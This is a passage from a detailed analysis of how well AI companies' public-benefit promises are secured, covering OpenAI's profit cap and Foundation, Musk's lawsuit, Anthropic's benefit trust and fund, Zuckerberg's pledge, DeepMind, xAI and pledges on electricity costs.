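The nonprofit would have done better under the cap once payouts passed about $338 billion with the original limits, or about $2.1 trillion with the rising limits. If OpenAI is an ordinary success, the nonprofit gained from the exchange, but if OpenAI earns the kind of money its founders had in mind in 2019, the nonprofit lost most of that money.

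Investors who now value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion presumably expect it to pay out at least that much eventually. A capped OpenAI might have raised less and be worth less, so the comparison is inexact. But the critics are right that the nonprofit gave up its claim on the largest gains, which the cap was meant to share.

In the exchange, Microsoft received 27% of the company, a stake that Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion. That was already more than the $92 billion Microsoft could reportedly have earned under its cap, and the stake's value was no longer limited.

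### The promise to keep AGI out of Microsoft's hands

Besides capping investors' profits, OpenAI limited which technology Microsoft could sell. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI named it the preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, Fortune (2019) reported. Anything more advanced would stay with OpenAI, whose board represented humanity and which did not intend AGI to make a financial return. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added that the company had no obligation to license even pre-AGI technology if doing so went against its mission.

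OpenAI's board alone would decide when the company had built AGI, so the board could in principle end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring AGI. According to press reports in late 2024, the two companies had privately agreed on a financial test for AGI, under which OpenAI's systems had to be capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

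The October 2025 agreement moved the decision on whether AGI had been reached from OpenAI to an independent panel of experts. This was sensible, since OpenAI had an interest in the answer, but by then the answer mattered much less. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, with safety guardrails, as PPC Land explained. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also agreed to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

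In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again. OpenAI would now pay the revenue share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total limit, and Microsoft's license would no longer be exclusive. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the new wording to mean that the AGI condition was gone. The limit is $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38b* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. Microsoft's receipts are thus partly capped again, but this time the money saved stays with OpenAI and benefits all its shareholders.

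OpenAI abandoned the license exclusion in October 2025, when it gave Microsoft access to models built after AGI. The nonprofit thereby lost the power to decide, free of any investor's claims, how the world would use what might be OpenAI's most valuable technology, though the exclusion had never promised anyone a payment.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed again in federal court on August 5. In April 2025, OpenAI countersued and accused him of trying to slow down a competitor to xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's side the same month that OpenAI countersued.

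In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dispose of the case without a trial, although she trimmed the claims against Microsoft, as Law360 reported. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial began in Oakland in late April. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, that left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman:

- breach of charitable trust, because they had allegedly turned a charity he had funded into a business;
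- unjust enrichment, because they had allegedly profited from doing so.

He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit structure undone.

Musk testified that Altman "stole a charity." His lawyers argued that OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit arm after 2019 and left the nonprofit as a shell. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and had objected only after OpenAI succeeded without him. They also argued that his donations came with no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

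On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The cut-off for the first claim was August 5, 2021, three years before the federal filing. The American Bazaar gives cut-offs in November 2021 and August 2022 for the other two.

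The verdict form covered only timing (The Decoder, 2026), and the court did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached one. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer called the lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor," but the jury made no finding on Musk's motives either.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge expected him to struggle, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

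A time limit like this one makes it hard to challenge a gradual change. In 2021 OpenAI still had its cap and was promising most of its future gains to the nonprofit, so a donor who sued then would have had trouble showing that the charity had lost anything. A donor who waited until the loss was obvious risked suing too late. Musk was an unusually poor plaintiff, given his rival company and his earlier wish to control OpenAI, but a donor with better motives would have faced the same deadline.

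### A verdict on the cap

OpenAI abandoned its profit cap entirely, so its investors can now keep all their returns, however large. Whether the foundation's shares are an adequate replacement depends on what the foundation does with them.

OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might change its structure, so it did not break an unconditional promise. But it also gave an assurance with that warning that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally," and few readers would have guessed that a change could mean unlimited returns for investors.

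The other reason is that the nonprofit agreed to exchange its distant claim on excess profits for shares. A beneficiary is normally free to make such a trade, and a charity might reasonably prefer to have shares now. But the board that accepted the shares on the nonprofit's behalf also oversaw the company that needed the investors' money. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on payouts, but that rule did not remove the conflict, because even directors without a stake were responsible for keeping the company funded.

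The attorneys general were the only outsiders with real power to object on the public's behalf. They won concessions on control and safety but allowed the cap to be removed. Microsoft, by contrast, had a contractual veto over changes to its own profit rights, and it left the negotiations with more than its cap would have allowed.

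## Is the OpenAI Foundation delivering what replaced the cap?

In exchange for its claim on profits above the cap, the OpenAI Foundation received ordinary shares, a warrant and continued control of the company. It has kept the few promises that have come due. Its largest promise, to give $25 billion, has no deadline, and at its first-year pace the Foundation would take about 25 years to give that much. California and Delaware negotiated useful powers over safety but did not require the Foundation to give away any particular amount.

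### Shares, votes and a warrant

The Foundation's 26% stake entitled it to 26% of whatever OpenAI paid its owners. Its control comes from separate Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors and to remove them at any time. Unlike most founders and foundations, the Foundation does not have to weigh giving against control, because it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the directors.

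The warrant pays only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. OpenAI says the Foundation receives more equity the further the price is above a set level when the warrant expires. If that level were $1,000 a share and the warrant covered 100 million shares, the Foundation would get nothing at a final price of $900. At $1,250, each right would be worth $250 and the whole warrant $25 billion, which OpenAI could settle with 20 million new shares. At $2,000, it would owe 50 million shares.

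A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Even if the shares rose twentyfold by 2035, the warrant would apparently pay nothing if they fell back to eight times their original price by 2040.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers. The Foundation's tax filing lists $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, of which $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the value of those rights without knowing the warrant's terms.

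The Foundation's stake in OpenAI has probably fallen from 26% since October 2025. Early in 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. *Scaling AI for everyone* put the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion after that round, or a little over 21% of the company. A smaller stake means a smaller share of any future payout, but it doesn't weaken the pledge, because OpenAI never promised to keep the stake at 26% and the Foundation's shares were worth more than before. California's agreement with OpenAI protects the Foundation's votes when the company issues new shares, but not its percentage.

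### Was it a fair exchange?

In a simple model, let V be the total OpenAI ever pays its owners, and let C be the most that capped investors and employees could have received. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. With its stake, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V is C/0.74, or about 1.35C.

If C is $1 trillion, the nonprofit does equally well under the cap and with its stake when OpenAI pays out about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion from its stake, compared with $4 trillion under the cap. Press reports in 2023 implied that C was roughly $250 billion, but if the limits really were going to rise by 20% a year, they would have reached $1 trillion in under eight years.

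Nobody knew in 2025 how much OpenAI would eventually pay out, so the nonprofit was exchanging one uncertain payoff for another. The next table compares the two using invented probabilities, with C still at $1 trillion.

| OpenAI's future | Assumed chance | Total paid out | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing | 60% | $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
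| Successful | 30% | $2,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $520 billion |
| Dominant | 10% | $5,000 billion | $4,000 billion | $1,300 billion |
| Average | | $1,400 billion | $700 billion | $364 billion |

Under these assumptions, the cap was worth almost twice as much on average as the stake, even though it would have paid nothing in six cases out of ten. A cautious charity might still prefer the stake, but one meant to share the gains from extremely powerful AI has less reason to, because those gains come mainly in the dominant case.

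The model leaves out several factors that would favor the stake over the cap. It excludes the warrant and values early and late money equally, although the cap would probably have paid out much later. But it also favors the stake by keeping it at 26%, even though the Foundation's percentage has already dropped.

The example's most important omission is the cap's effect on OpenAI itself. If investors would have refused to pay for enough computing power under the old structure, a capped OpenAI would have earned less. The stake would match the cap only if removing the cap raised the average payout from $1.4 trillion to about $2.7 trillion. That is possible, since a company that cannot buy computing power may become unable to compete, but it is a large assumption.

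In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion. He cited the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the capped claims came to about $272 billion, but thought it was too low. At that estimate and OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $228 billion under the cap, against $130 billion from its stake, a loss of $98 billion. Mowshowitz's larger figure depends on OpenAI becoming far more valuable. That is a fair assumption when valuing a claim on extreme profits, but it makes any single number very uncertain. "Theft" is too strong a word for an exchange that the nonprofit's own board approved and two attorneys general reviewed.

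Mowshowitz also pointed out a possible discrepancy in Microsoft's share. OpenAI had said that Microsoft held 32.5% of the for-profit arm before the deal, leaving out recent funding rounds. If that figure also left out the nonprofit, giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's share to about 24%, but Microsoft ended up with 27%, a difference worth around $15 billion. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous, so this is a reason to ask for the full calculations, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft got part of the charity's money.

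### What happened when health insurers converted

California had faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when many nonprofit health insurers wanted to become for-profit companies. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of it on the stock market. Blue Cross remained a nonprofit and kept the rest, so it argued that it had not converted and owed nothing to charity.

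State regulators and consumer groups disagreed. Blue Cross offered about $100 million, spread over many years. In 1996, after long negotiations, it transferred its whole interest, worth roughly $3 billion, to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The public received about thirty times the first offer because officials insisted on the full value of what the nonprofit owned.

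Other states did less well. When Virginia's Blue Cross plan, Trigon, became a listed company in 1997, it paid $175 million to the state treasury and created no health foundation. Much depended on how state law classified the insurer and how hard officials bargained.

WellPoint's shares traded every day, so California's regulators, and anyone else, could see roughly what Blue Cross's holding was worth. The officials who reviewed OpenAI had no public share price to use, and the hardest thing to value was a claim that would pay only after investors had received hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's board took advice from independent financial advisers, but the public cannot see how they priced that claim. An auction might have tested their price, although it is hard to imagine who else could have bought the right to OpenAI's excess profits.

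The health conversions also separated the charity from the company much more thoroughly. The California HealthCare Foundation sold its WellPoint shares over several years and passed most of the proceeds to the Endowment, while a voting trust limited its influence over WellPoint. The Endowment then had a diversified fund and no need to protect an insurer. Under a later California law, a nonprofit health plan that converts must set aside its full value for a charity independent of the new company, but the law does not cover AI companies.

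The OpenAI Foundation was supposed to keep control of its company, so separating the two completely would have defeated part of its purpose. That control could be more valuable to the public than money if it stops OpenAI from releasing a dangerous system. But directors who run both organizations may find it hard to decide when the charity should sell shares or overrule the company, a problem the WellPoint foundations did not have.

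### The conditions in California and Delaware

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) includes several terms on safety and control. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

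Mowshowitz condemned the financial terms but thought these provisions were about as good as anyone could expect. He quoted the Midas Project's warning that the provisions' effect depends on what counts as a safety issue. If OpenAI treats launch dates and computing budgets as ordinary business, it could still make most of its important decisions based on shareholders' interests.

The Foundation's board and the company's board overlap heavily. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor still chairs both. The Foundation's board can hardly supervise a company that nearly all its members already run, though OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance." *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined OpenAI's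 boards in July 2026. If no one has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve on both.

OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the recapitalization, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

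That satisfies Delaware's condition, which required two directors who were not on the company's board. California's wording is stricter because it refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director." If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, OpenAI should have used an existing director to meet the condition. Christiano is probably better for the public than an existing director would have been, so the attorney general would have little reason to complain. He knows the technology and has no seat on the company's board to give up.

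The agreement also gives California a chance to intervene before major changes. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a weakening of the Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The Foundation has to pay for any experts the state needs to review such a change. But the notice requirement doesn't give the state a veto. If the directors decided to give up control, the state would have three weeks to persuade them otherwise or ask a court to stop them.

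The agreement is much stronger than a press statement because the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute and the terms last until both sides consent in writing to end them. The attorney general's approval of the deal also relied on OpenAI having disclosed everything important, so evidence that it had hidden something could lead the state to reopen that approval. However, only the state and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, so charities and private citizens cannot sue under it. It sets no fines, and a future attorney general could agree to end it. Some of the main duties also apply only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which the agreement lets the Foundation's board give up.

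Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained largely the same terms, including the committee's power to halt a release and advance notice of significant governance changes. She also warned that she might take legal action if OpenAI failed to act in the public interest. With two states involved, oversight is less likely to lapse if one of them loses interest.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's firing of Altman in November 2023, but that episode supports his conclusion because staff and investors reversed the decision within days. The Foundation now has better legal powers than that board had, but it faces even more pressure from investors not to use them.

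The agreement covers money in much less detail. It requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models without charge, and the Foundation's board has the final word if the two disagree. That should save the Foundation from spending charitable money on OpenAI's products, though the groups it funds could still become paying customers. The agreement requires the Foundation to follow its charitable purpose, but contains no terms on the $25 billion or on how much the Foundation must give each year.

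### The first year's giving

The nonprofit did little charitable work of its own while the cap was in place. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its research into the for-profit arm, and it made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to Newsday. The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2024 lists net assets of $14.0 million but puts no value on its claim to profits above the cap, so the jump to net assets of $167 billion a year later overstates how much richer it became.

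In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million. Almost all of it came from the $50 million fund for community groups that OpenAI had announced before the recapitalization. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported the first awards that December. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced the remaining $9.5 million and a commitment of another $50 million for 2026. The 208 recipients of the first grants could spend the money as they chose.

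The Foundation started giving on a larger scale in 2026. In March, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending toward the $25 billion. By early December, it had approved about $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing. Approvals are therefore ahead of schedule, but payments lag behind them.

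The delay is partly due to how new the Foundation is. In March it was still looking for an executive director, and in August it described its team as small and advertised more than 20 jobs. If it rushed to spend billions with so few staff, it would probably waste some of the money. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences program, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. The heads of its other two main programs, Wojciech Zaremba and Anna Makanju, both came from OpenAI, which gives the Foundation useful knowledge but does little to make it independent of the company.

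Private foundations in the United States must distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, and usually have until the end of the following year to do so. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which counts as a public charity. The same status exempts it from the limit on business holdings that forces most private foundations to sell large stakes. The Foundation's early giving is well below the 5% standard:

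| Measure | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | About $1 billion | 0.6% |
| One year at 5% | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Whole commitment | $25 billion | 15% |

The comparison with 2025 is unfair because the Foundation held the shares for only the last nine weeks of that year. A private foundation would have owed 5%, prorated for those weeks, or roughly $1.5 billion, by the end of 2026. The Foundation has approved about two-thirds of that amount and paid out less than it has approved. The gap would then grow quickly, since a private foundation with $167 billion would have to distribute the full $25 billion in about three years.

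The Foundation's best excuse is that it cannot easily sell its shares, because OpenAI is still a private company. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock-market listing but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Dina mentions 2027 as a possibility. Even after a listing, selling several billion dollars of shares could lower their price.

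This excuse does not fully explain the slow start. In the week of the recapitalization, the OpenAI Forum, which hosts the company's public events, described the nonprofit as able to put its resources to work immediately. The Foundation also found hundreds of millions of dollars to pay out in 2026. Its old reserves were far too small for that, so the money must have come from selling shares, borrowing, or cash from OpenAI or other donors. It could presumably raise more in these ways, and it would not lose control by selling ordinary shares.

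The stated beneficiaries have changed little. "Health and curing diseases" is now "life sciences and curing diseases," and Taylor's plans for AI resilience cover biological threats, children's safety and independent testing of models. Taylor also named jobs and the economic effects of AI as an area for the first $1 billion. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's homepage listed three priority programs, and jobs was not one of them. OpenAI's written announcement of the $25 billion did not mention jobs, but in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said AI resilience included "economic impact." Dropping jobs altogether would make the pledge narrower than Altman described it. The Foundation may still fund work on jobs under another heading, so it is too early to call the omission a dilution of the pledge.

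### What has fallen due

The table gives a verdict on each of OpenAI's and the Foundation's main promises as of December 2026.

| Promise | Due | Progress | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% of the company | October 2025 | Shares issued | Kept |
| First $50 million for community groups | No date | All awarded | Kept |
| Second director on the Foundation's board only | October 2026 | Christiano appointed in September | Kept, with some doubt about California's wording |
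| Another $50 million for community groups | 2026 | Applications opened in June | Not yet due |
| At least $1 billion in a year | March 2027 | About $1 billion approved, part of it paid | Not yet due |
| $25 billion for health and AI resilience | No date | An unstated part of the $1 billion | Not yet due |
| Extra shares under the warrant | October 2040 | Share price must rise more than tenfold | Not yet due |

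The promises kept so far were easy to keep. Issuing shares required only a legal agreement, and $50 million is 0.03% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The safety powers are harder to assess because they matter most when the committee wants to stop a release that the company badly wants to make.

The Foundation's $25 billion pledge has no deadline, so it could lose much of its value. Paid at $1 billion a year, it would be worth only about $14 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. The Foundation could remove most of the doubt by setting a date. To finish by the end of 2035, it would need to pay about $2.7 billion a year from 2027, less than 2% of the assets in its latest tax filing.

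## How firmly are the promises of Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta tied down?

Of these four companies, Anthropic has promised the public the largest share of its equity, but Anthropic, its founders and its staff still hold almost all of that equity. Mark Zuckerberg pledged 99% of his Meta shares in 2015 and has since given away a few percent of his fortune. Google refused to give DeepMind, its AI laboratory, a more independent legal structure, and xAI quietly dropped its status as a public benefit corporation. Smaller promises about electricity bills are more secure in places where utilities have turned them into contracts.

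### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the sale had closed at $83 a share. That sale and a private sale to Google, Microsoft and five chip companies brought in nearly $120 billion in total, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The new owners have little power over the company's promises. The founders' special share outvotes all the publicly traded shares combined, and the shares of Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, carry no general vote.

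The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns one share of a class called Class T. This share lets the trust elect and remove directors but pays no dividends. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
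- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

A fifth seat is empty. Bernanke joined only in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced in January, was no longer a trustee by October. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. They choose new trustees by majority vote, and Anthropic's board gets advance notice of each choice.

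Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but it can choose only three of them freely. To appoint or remove the fourth, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes. If the trust and the founders disagreed, each could count on three directors. In early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, and loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

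The current arrangement is weaker than the original design. Anthropic's trust was eventually going to elect three of the five directors on its own, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023. The trust does have a majority, but the founders now have a say in it.

The trust is still much stronger than Ben & Jerry's independent board, because Anthropic's directors can replace the chief executive and control the budget. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, points out that the trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors it elects. If it disagrees with them, it has to go to the trouble of removing them, and it may be unable to remove a majority.

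A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, as Anthropic has acknowledged since 2023. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, which presumably sets the size of the majority required. Before the listing, the charter also let shareholders convert the Class T share into an ordinary share, but only if the trust and large majorities of several shareholder classes agreed.

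The listing gave insiders more of this power. Anthropic created a class of employee shares that vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This arrangement protects the trust from a hostile new owner, but not from founders whom employees support. At OpenAI in 2023, almost all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board that had fired him.

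The trust should gain power as the founders leave. Their special share lapses after the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

None of this sends money to the public. The trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits, so it can affect the company's giving only through the directors it elects.

### What has left Anthropic's hands

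Roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares are set aside for public purposes, according to KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The company's fund accounts for 5 percentage points of that and the founders' pledge for about 8. Employees' pledges and the company's match make up the rest.

The fund received 846.8 million shares, worth $70.3 billion at the IPO price, according to the final prospectus (reported in 日本時事新聞, *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出*, 2026). But because Anthropic owns the fund, accounting rules do not count these shares as outstanding. Other shareholders' stakes will be diluted only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

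Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes until it adopts separate rules. Four managers will then take over: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; their co-founder Jack Clark; and Shah, the trust's chair. Shah has no financial stake in Anthropic, but the three founders could presumably outvote him.

The fund can also receive more shares if the price rises. The first milestone is $124.50, 50% above the IPO price, and each later milestone is 50% above the last. The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and their average closing price over the ten days before the contribution must be above it too. The board may then give the fund up to 2% of the company's shares. At the June share count, a full 2% would be about 339 million shares, worth $42 billion at the first milestone price.

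The word "may" leaves Anthropic's board free to let every milestone pass without adding anything, and the board will face that choice just when the gift has become most expensive. OpenAI, by contrast, owes the OpenAI Foundation more shares if its share price meets the conditions of the Foundation's warrant.

Anthropic's suppliers have much firmer claims on the company than charities do. Zinner reports that Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, almost exactly what the fund's shares were worth at the IPO price. Suppliers could sue if Anthropic did not pay. If Anthropic ran short of cash and took back the fund's shares, no charity would have a contractual right to stop it.

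The employee match is the part of the 20% closest to a completed gift. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to 日本時事新聞, and the match cost the company $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6% of its operating expenses. Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter and another 28 million after September, together worth about $4.9 billion at the IPO price. Once those shares belong to a charity or a donor-advised fund, neither Anthropic nor the employee can take them back. Shares that employees have promised but not yet handed over are less certain.

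The founders' pledge to give away 80% is still only an intention, which they can revoke, and each founder can decide when to give, how much and to whom. Fortune (2026) describes the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth, but the prospectus refers to 80% of their shares. The difference is small while nearly all their wealth is in Anthropic, but it could grow if they sell shares and invest the money elsewhere.

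The founders could make part of the pledge irrevocable now by giving shares to an independent charity. They cannot sell shares for up to a year after the IPO, but such restrictions usually allow gifts to a charity that agrees to the same limits. A completed gift would be much better evidence that they will keep the pledge than another statement of intent.

### Zuckerberg's 99%

In December 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, during their lives. They chose the same legal form as Anthropic's fund, a limited liability company (LLC). In a public letter to their newborn daughter, they set two broad aims, advancing human potential and promoting equality.

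The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's LLC, can make grants, invest in companies and pay for political advocacy, whereas Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Unlike a private foundation, the Initiative does not have to pay out a minimum amount or publish its accounts. Zuckerberg controls it, so no charity has a right to the shares he moves into it.

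By 2025 the initiative had made about $7 billion in grants, and Zuckerberg's fortune had grown to more than $200 billion. The formula that Collins and colleagues used for the Giving Pledge gives this a score of roughly 3%. The grant total may leave out some of the initiative's spending on its own laboratories and engineers, but including it would not change the score much.

In November 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative planned to spend $10 billion on basic science over the next decade. At $1 billion a year, it would take 200 years to give away $200 billion. Zuckerberg is 42 and could give more later, but even if his fortune stopped growing, he would need to give about $4 billion a year to give it away in 50 years.

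The couple have also narrowed their aims. They began with education, disease, internet access and stronger communities, and later funded work on immigration and criminal justice. In 2025 the initiative stopped funding social advocacy and made biomedical research its main focus. A free school that Chan had co-founded for poor families in East Palo Alto, California, said it would close in 2026 after losing the couple's support. The couple promised $50 million to the communities affected.

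Equality was one of the pledge's two aims, and the families who used the school could not hold the couple to it, though medical research may well do more good per dollar than the work the couple dropped. The 99% is not yet due, but the couple have already diluted the pledge's purpose. Anthropic's fund has the same legal form and an even broader purpose, so its managers could change direction just as easily.

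Zuckerberg's wish to keep control of Facebook also complicated his pledge. In 2016 the company proposed a class of nonvoting shares that would have let him give away most of his stock without losing his voting majority. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before he was due to testify. Anthropic's founders avoided this problem with their special share.

All of this concerns Zuckerberg's own money. Meta itself has not promised the public any share of its profits.

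### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders wanted to limit Google's control over advanced AI. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never named the members. The Economist's sister magazine, 1843, reported in 2019 that a signed agreement gave this board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

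DeepMind's founders also spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. One of their ideas was a structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the talks had ended without a deal. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story the next month, reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

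By then DeepMind had little to bargain with, since Google already owned it and paid for its research. Google's parent company had also written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. The directors of Ben & Jerry's got their protections into a contract before they sold, when they could still have refused. DeepMind's founders also obtained the ethics board before selling, but its terms were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was following them.

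Google had never promised DeepMind's independence to anyone outside the company, so ending the talks did not break a pledge to the public. Its benefit-sharing promise is the one behind google.org, a pledge of about 1% of its equity and profits, and it weakened that pledge.

However, DeepMind has given away some of its work irrevocably. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. In July 2021 DeepMind promised to expand a free database of these predictions to more than 100 million proteins, and a year later the database had more than 200 million. The license lets anyone copy and reuse the data, even commercially, and Google cannot revoke it for data already released. DeepMind put tighter limits on AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, which Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses to develop drugs.

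### How xAI dropped its public purpose

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. That status did not commit the company to giving away any money, and xAI had dropped it by May 9, 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its public mission.

xAI did not announce the change. CNBC reported it in August 2025, more than 15 months later, from Nevada's corporate records. Musk's lawyers had gone on describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court after it had stopped being one. Because the public has no say in such a change, a private company may be able to drop its public purpose before outsiders notice.

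It would be much harder for Anthropic to drop its purpose quietly now that it is listed. Gadinis thinks investors' questions may do as much as any part of Anthropic's structure to keep it open about its conduct. But disclosure only lets the public find out that a company has dropped its purpose, and gives nobody the power to stop it.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI and raised $75 billion in its June 2026 IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Neither company appears to have promised the public a share of its profits. Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, and that promise is not yet due, but his foundation's record is discouraging. It ended 2023 about $421 million short of the legally required minimum payout, though it had another year to make up the difference.

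### Electricity bills and training

Data centers can raise their neighbors' electricity bills, because utilities have to build power stations and lines to serve the data centers. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for its electricity to cover these costs and not to ask for local property tax breaks. That month OpenAI made a similar promise about electricity for its Stargate data centers, and Anthropic followed in February. In March seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. The pledge has no penalties, and a household whose bill goes up cannot claim anything under it.

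"Paying our way" is also ambiguous. Suppose that existing customers in a region need 100,000 megawatts of generating capacity, and new data centers need another 5,000, which raises the price of capacity from $100 to $130 per megawatt per day. The data centers pay their own bill in full, about $237 million a year, but the existing customers pay about $1.1 billion a year more.

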